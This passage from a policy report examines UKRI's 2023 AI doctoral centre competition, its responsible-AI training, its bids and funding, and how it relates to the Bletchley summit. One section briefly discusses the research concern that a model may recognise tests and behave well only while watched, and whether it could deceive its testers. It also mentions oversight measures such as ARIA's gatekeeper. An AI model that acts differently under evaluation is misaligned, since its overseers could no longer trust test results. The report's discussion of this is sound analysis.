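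Edinburgh's Biomedical Innovation centre has the best-documented strand on responsible research and innovation. The University of Edinburgh bases this training on courses from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and staff from the centre helped to develop the courses. The three modules cover the meaning of responsibility, the stages of an AI project, and the SAFE-D principles. These principles are sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship, and do not include safety.

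Students also write case studies about problems in their own research. They present these to other students, supervisors and outsiders, then revise them and publish them on the institute's Turing Commons website for others to use. This is more demanding than discussing other people's scandals, because students have to find possible harms in work they care about. The centre also runs at least one masterclass a year, on subjects such as foresight and regulation, and uses "serious games" such as card games, ethical hackathons and Lego building. Edinburgh does not give the total hours, and they may vary because it fits the modules to each student's needs.

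Bristol's Practice-Oriented AI centre teaches the legal and ethical context of AI within its main first-year module, according to the University of Bristol. Students also build a portfolio of other skills, including responsible innovation. Peter Flach, who led the bid, told the University of Bristol that the core aim was for students "to take responsibility for the implementation of AI solutions". However, the students' research mainly applies AI to science, health, energy and the creative industries.

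Four other centres count as strands, judging only by their bids. Imperial's Digital Healthcare team wanted to develop "patient-ready" AI that meets the ethical, legal and regulatory demands of medicine. Lincoln's SUSTAIN team planned research on AI that farmers and others could understand, and a carbon budget for each student's work. One of the Southampton centre's four research themes is the environmental impact of AI itself. Surrey's centre aims to make digital media accessible to everyone, which is a social goal but covers only a small part of responsible AI.

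The bids from Manchester and Oxford contain much less about responsible innovation. The Manchester team, bidding with Cambridge for the Decision Making for Complex Systems centre, wrote that students would benefit from the support for responsible innovation and equality "already in place at both Universities". Oxford's Intelligent Earth team mentioned neither responsible innovation nor ethics.

UKRI required the training at every centre, so this doesn't show that Oxford's students go without it. The summaries come from the outline stage, when responsible innovation was not one of the criteria, so teams had little reason to write much about it. Edinburgh's Biomedical Innovation team mentioned responsible innovation and ethics only briefly, in a list that also included public outreach, but later built the substantial programme described above. Manchester and Oxford may have done the same.

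### The bids that lost

Three more teams reached the final 32 with bids centred on safe or responsible AI, but UKRI did not fund them.

King's and Imperial wanted to follow their 2019 centre with one in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI). They still considered symbolic AI particularly suitable for safety and trust, but now proposed to train students in neural networks and other data-driven methods too, and in combining these with symbolic AI. They also planned to teach law, philosophy and social science.

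Nottingham's TOLERANCE bid proposed to train 60 students to build trustworthiness into AI from the start, in small groups each focused on a sector such as finance or health. Glasgow's Human RAISe would have given 53 students a multidisciplinary master's year, followed by research on topics such as privacy, inclusion and collaboration between people and AI.

Of the seven bids centred on safety, responsibility or citizens, four won (57%), compared with eight of the other 25 (32%). These numbers are too small to show a clear advantage. If UKRI had drawn the 12 winners at random, these seven bids would have won at least four places about 22% of the time.

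The result also depends on which bids are counted in the group. Exeter's unsuccessful bid for a centre on a "just environmental transformation" made data justice, governance and ethics one of its three foundation subjects. Adding that bid to the group lowers the group's success rate to four in eight (50%), against eight in 24 (33%) for the rest. Adding Bristol's bid instead raises the rate to five in eight (63%), against seven in 24 (29%). If Exeter joins and Northumbria leaves, the gap narrows to three in seven (43%) against nine in 25 (36%).

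The gap is larger when the bids are divided by whether their summaries mention ethics or responsibility at all. Nine of the 32 summaries do not, and of those bids only Oxford's won, compared with 11 of the other 23. Choosing the 12 winners at random would produce a result at least this unfavourable to the nine about 6% of the time. However, the nine were mostly in fields such as physics, chemistry, energy and transport, and UKRI may have rejected the other eight for unrelated reasons. The final panels also judged much longer proposals than these summaries.

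UKRI has not published its reasons for rejecting the three specialist bids, but it may have found them too general. King's, Nottingham and Glasgow proposed to cover AI as a whole, whereas York, Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt each applied safety or responsibility to a particular kind of technology. After the outline stage, UKRI had told responsible AI teams to explain what they meant by the term, which is probably easier for a team that works on robots. But Northumbria's broad bid won, so generality can be only part of the explanation.

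### Continuity between the rounds

At least nine of the 32 bids clearly continued a 2019 centre, judging by their titles, teams and summaries. Four of the nine won: both Edinburgh bids, Imperial's healthcare bid and Bristol's bid. The bids from King's, Leeds, Queen Mary, Swansea and UCL lost. Existing centres did only slightly better than the other bidders, who won with eight of their 23 bids.

Edinburgh's language centre changed the most. In 2019 its title was "Natural Language Processing", and there was little sign that responsibility was part of its research. The 2023 centre has "responsible and trustworthy" in its title and a professor of design informatics as its director, though Mirella Lapata, whom UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* lists as the 2019 centre's leader, was also on the new team. The law school's involvement and the course on responsible NLP suggest that the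 change went beyond relabelling the old research to fit UKRI's new priority area.

Neither of the 2019 centres that specialised in safety or responsibility won funding for a successor. Bath is not among the 32 finalists, and whether it submitted an outline is not public. All four 2023 specialists are therefore new to the role, and three of them (York, Heriot-Watt and Northumbria) are at universities that did not lead a centre in 2019.

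King's College London has since reused the STaR-AI name for its King's Prize Doctoral Programme. The university presents the programme as building on the 2019 centre but lists only its own departments, so Imperial no longer seems to be involved. The "King's Prize" name suggests that King's pays for the programme, but the university's description doesn't identify a funder.

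## Did the 2023 round reflect the turn to frontier AI safety?

The 2023 round reflected the new concern with frontier AI mainly in its publicity. The government named the winning centres the day before the Bletchley Park summit and promised that their students would learn about safe AI. But UKRI had settled its priorities by January 2023, before frontier AI became a political priority. None of the 32 teams in the final stage described research on the severe risks of the most capable models.

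### The competition and the summit

While UKRI was choosing the centres, the government set up a taskforce on advanced AI, announced the summit and founded an institute to test the most capable models.

| Date | UKRI competition | Frontier AI and government policy |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Government announces the £117 million | |
| 29–30 November 2022 | Call opens on the 29th | OpenAI releases ChatGPT on the 30th |
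| 23 February 2023 | Deadline for outline proposals | |
| 14 March 2023 | | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 24–26 April 2023 | Panel assesses outlines on the 25th and 26th | Government announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models on the 24th |
| 9 May 2023 | Call for full proposals opens | |
| 7 June 2023 | | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces an AI safety summit |
| 13 July 2023 | Deadline for full proposals | |
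| September 2023 | Interviews on the 20th and 21st | The taskforce, now the Frontier AI Taskforce, reports on its progress on the 7th |
| 26 October 2023 | | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 31 October 2023 | Government and UKRI name the 12 winners | |
| 1–2 November 2023 | | Summit at Bletchley Park; the taskforce becomes the institute |

The teams therefore had less than three months between the release of ChatGPT and the outline deadline, and submitted their outlines before GPT-4 came out. UKRI had made its plans even earlier. In slides for applicants, UKRI (2023) said the money came from the 2022 Spring Statement and was meant to refresh the existing set of centres. In a planning document from November 2022, UKRI (2022) listed the Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit, among those it had consulted. The document's aims were to fund a balanced set of centres that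 matched the country's skills needs, produce talented researchers and support good training. UKRI did not mention risks from AI in these aims.

"Responsible and trustworthy AI" was already one of the seven priority areas in the January slides, so UKRI cannot have added it in response to the summit. UKRI may have added the compulsory page on each centre's "Approach to responsible AI" later. For the outline stage, it asked for a three-page case and some standard forms, and told applicants to send "no further documents". The page appears among the requirements for full proposals, which UKRI issued in May, after the release of GPT-4 but before Sunak announced the summit. But UKRI had always intended to give details of the second stage in May, so it may have planned the page from the start. Either way, the topics UKRI suggested for the page, such as fairness and privacy, have little to do with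 frontier AI.

### How ministers presented the centres

The summit concentrated on frontier AI, especially the dangers that people would use advanced models for cyber or biological attacks and that developers would lose control of them. The UK government's *Britain to be made AI match-fit with £118 million skills package*, the press release that named the centres, linked them to this agenda. It called AI safety a crucial area in which the country needed research talent, and promised that the centres would train every student in "responsible, trustworthy, and safe AI". This went further than UKRI's instructions to bidders, which did not include safety among the example topics for the training. UKRI's own announcement mentioned the summit under the heading "Responsible and trustworthy AI", as if the summit and the priority area had the same subject.

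Most of the press release, however, was about skills and productivity. Its examples of the centres' specialisms were healthcare, new treatments and productivity in the NHS. Besides the centres, the package included scholarships and a visa scheme for researchers. The press release also listed AI projects outside the package, such as the use of AI to read chest scans at 64 NHS trusts. The centres accounted for £117 million of the package's £118 million, and the government had already announced that money. The date required no special effort either, since UKRI had been telling applicants since January to expect results in mid-autumn. Ministers probably collected announcements that were nearly ready and used them in the week of the summit.

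The timing of the final decisions is better evidence of political influence. The interviews took place more than three months after Sunak announced the summit, and UKRI had reserved the right to consider the balance between priority areas as well as the quality of each bid, so it could have favoured safety. York's centre on safety assurance did win, but York was a strong candidate anyway because it already had a long-established research group and an international programme on the safety of autonomous systems. As a group, the bids on safety and responsibility did only slightly better than expected by chance.

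UKRI could also choose only from what teams had proposed in February. It told the finalists in its slides that they could add partners and investigators and improve their plans within the original scope, but could make no other substantive changes. A team could have added a course on frontier AI over the summer, but could not have turned a centre for robotics or healthcare into one for frontier safety.

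### What the finalists proposed

UKRI published 32 summaries of the proposals the panels had to choose from. None discusses dangerous capabilities, catastrophic misuse or loss of control over advanced models. The word "existential" appears in two, from St Andrews and Oxford, and both teams were writing about the environment.

Five summaries mention ChatGPT or language models by name, for very different reasons:

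- Edinburgh's language team cited claims that ChatGPT would change how people search for information and write.
- Southampton's sustainability team was concerned about the carbon emissions from training such models.
- The team at Queen's University Belfast used ChatGPT as an example of what machine learning can do with correlations, and contrasted this with the discovery of causes.
- Nottingham Trent's team wanted to use language models to suggest exercise programmes, community groups and other support to patients.
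- Bristol's team thought that large language models were dominating the headlines while the main challenge lay elsewhere, in getting AI systems to work closely with experts.

The Bristol team called this "alignment", meaning something like cooperation, for example between a diagnostic system and the doctors who know what they need from it. This differs from the value alignment that some students at King's and Imperial had studied.

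York's summary comes closest to the summit's concerns. The team warned that failures of AI could cause harm "often at a large scale", and planned to study how people hand over control as systems become more autonomous. But the summary's examples were cancer screening and self-driving cars. In both, engineers know what the system is for and worry that it will do the job badly. Loss of control in the summit's sense would mean that a model pursued its own goals and people could not stop it.

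Some teams worked on topics where concern about misuse would have been natural. Strathclyde's chemists and Queen Mary's drug discovery team both planned to use AI to search huge numbers of possible molecules. A hostile user could run a similar search for poisons, but neither summary mentions this risk. UKRI's priority area for defence and security included AI that finds weaknesses in software, which is also useful to attackers, but none of the 32 titles is about defence or cybersecurity.

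The summaries are short and aimed at general readers, so a team might have been interested in such risks without mentioning them. "Frontier AI" was also not yet a common term in February 2023. One team's omission therefore tells us little, but these reasons don't easily explain why none of the 32 teams mentioned such risks, including seven whose main subject was safety, responsibility or citizens.

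The terms of the competition may partly explain this. UKRI wanted centres on the "applications and implications" of AI, and directed teams interested in its mathematical and computational foundations to EPSRC's parallel competition unless their work had a clear application. Theoretical work on how a model acquires its goals would have fitted poorly. Testing models for dangerous capabilities could have fitted under responsible and trustworthy AI, but UKRI did not suggest it when describing that area.

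Later descriptions of the centres keep the original emphasis. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) in Responsible and Trustworthy in-the-world NLP* repeats the bid's aim of language technology that is "people-centred and trusted by society". Edinburgh Law School's *Applications now open to Responsible NLP Centre for Doctoral Training Studentships* (2025), a call for 2026 applications, still describes the centre as a programme for studying and designing real-world applications.

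### The dispute over existential risk

Ibrahim Habli, the director of York's centre, was openly impatient with the summit's main theme. In an interview on the centre's blog about the future of AI, he hoped that billionaires and politicians "may eventually get bored of the existential risk narrative", so that people could concentrate on the benefits of AI and on reducing any harm. This was a light-hearted personal answer, not a statement of the centre's policy. The interview is undated, but in the order of posts in the University of York's *SAINTS Centre for Doctoral Training* (2025), it comes before *Applying for SAINTS CDT* (2024), which the university published on 27 November 2024.

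Habli gave no argument in the interview, but the outline of one is clear from Habli's other work. Engineers already have methods for showing that dangerous systems are acceptably safe, and hospitals and carmakers need those methods for AI now. Attention and money are limited, so a debate about human extinction may draw both away from patients whom a faulty system could harm this year. In the same set of interviews, Jennifer Chubb, who leads the centre's work on responsible AI, worried instead that AI was moving too quickly for anyone to assess its effects properly, and criticised big technology companies for firing their responsible AI teams.

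People who want separate research on frontier risks can accept that AI in hospitals needs safety engineers, but they doubt that the same methods will work for the most capable models, partly because those methods need so much evidence. Suppose engineers want to be 95% confident that a system causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million uses. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing no disaster in *n* uses would be (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about three million. The engineers would therefore need about three million realistic uses without a disaster.

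A screening service can gather this kind of evidence on missed cancers because each error does limited harm and the hospital can learn from it. If a disaster could kill millions of people, engineers need to prevent even the first one, so they would have to rely on tests. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over, and three million successful tests would then reveal little about how it behaves in use. Researchers therefore want to know whether a model can tell when it is being tested, and whether they can detect dangerous intentions by examining its internal workings. Safety engineers have not had to ask these questions about aircraft or signalling systems.

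Habli's side has a reasonable answer to part of this. Nuclear engineers cannot wait for accidents either, so they combine tests with backup systems, physical limits and arguments about the design. A developer could similarly restrict what a model can do, have other systems watch it, and explain in a safety case why these measures are enough. In 2025, Habli and several colleagues proposed a structure for AI safety cases meant to cover general-purpose frontier models as well as narrower systems. The two sides therefore disagree less about methods than the remark suggests, and more about priorities. Priorities matter for a centre that will train about 60 people, because a student who spends four years on hospital software cannot use that time to study whether a frontier model can deceive its testers.

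### What the students went on to study

Students partly choose their own topics, so centres that did not plan to work on frontier AI might still have moved towards it. No complete list of projects at SAINTS or at D2AIR, the robotics centre, seems to be public, so it is impossible to count how many concern language models, AI agents, model evaluations or safety cases.

The clues from York suggest a mixture. The reading in the University of York's *Applicant FAQs* includes a paper, co-written by Habli, on building an "ethics assurance case" for healthcare voice agents, AI systems that talk to patients. Such a case applies the structure of a safety case to ethical questions. Another item on the list calls for more sociological research on AI and inequality. A law studentship that the centre advertised in 2025 was on how the law should adapt to AI and help to regulate it. A student could apply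 that topic to frontier models but would not have to.

Counting projects on language models would be a poor measure of how much Edinburgh's language centre works on frontier safety, because language technology is the centre's whole subject. A student might examine how a chatbot affects call-centre workers, or how to design one with people who have speech difficulties, without asking whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. The first two questions belong to responsible AI and the third to frontier safety, even if all three concern the same model.

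Four of the titles in the University of Edinburgh's *CDT Doctoral Researchers* suggest that the first intake at its Biomedical Innovation centre has kept to medicine, as the centre promised. They concern the control of brain activity in neurological conditions, differences between people with myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME), the course of depression over a lifetime, and changes in cells as disease progresses.

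Work closer to frontier safety is easier to find at the 2019 centre run by King's and Imperial. One student, Matt MacDermott, began a project on safe reinforcement learning before the summit and described a wider interest in how to create artificial agents that act in line with human values, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI. Another, Luke Thorburn, studied how to align content moderation and recommendation systems with society's interests. The centre also has the doctoral programme's clearest link to the AI Security Institute, which funded later research by the centre's graduate Richard Willis. UKRI rejected the centre's bid for renewal the same autumn the government founded the institute.

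The 2023 centres could still change direction. The third of their five intakes was due to start in autumn 2026, and the first students are not due to finish until 2028. A new student at York or Edinburgh can propose a thesis on AI agents if a supervisor will take it on.

### Where the money for frontier safety went

The government paid for frontier safety mostly through new bodies. The taskforce's initial £100 million was nearly as much as UKRI gave to all 12 doctoral centres. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests models and funds outside research. In 2024 it partnered with UKRI to announce £8.5 million for research on protecting society from the risks of AI. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control,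 with UKRI among the backers. UKRI has therefore come to support frontier safety through research grants rather than a dedicated doctoral centre.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government created to fund ambitious and risky research, committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, about six times what UKRI gave an average 2023 centre. The programme's founding idea was a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and allow only those it could prove acceptably safe. King's and Imperial had been training students in similar methods since 2019, on a smaller scale. Like those methods, the gatekeeper depends on an accurate model.

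UKRI's doctoral students have benefited from more recent funding, but not because of frontier safety. In May 2025, the University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) offered the law student £20,780. By November, the University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advertised between £21,000 and £31,000, so the best-paid new students could receive almost 50% more. The higher rate comes from the TechExpert pilot, part of the £187 million TechFirst programme. The UK government's *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people* presents TechFirst as a way to prepare people of all ages for careers in technology. Better pay may help York compete with AI companies for good candidates, but it does not change what students study.

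UKRI's AI strategy of February 2026 keeps the phrase "responsible and trustworthy AI". As in 2023, a team that wanted to train doctoral students in frontier AI safety could make a case under that heading, but would have to explain why its work fits.
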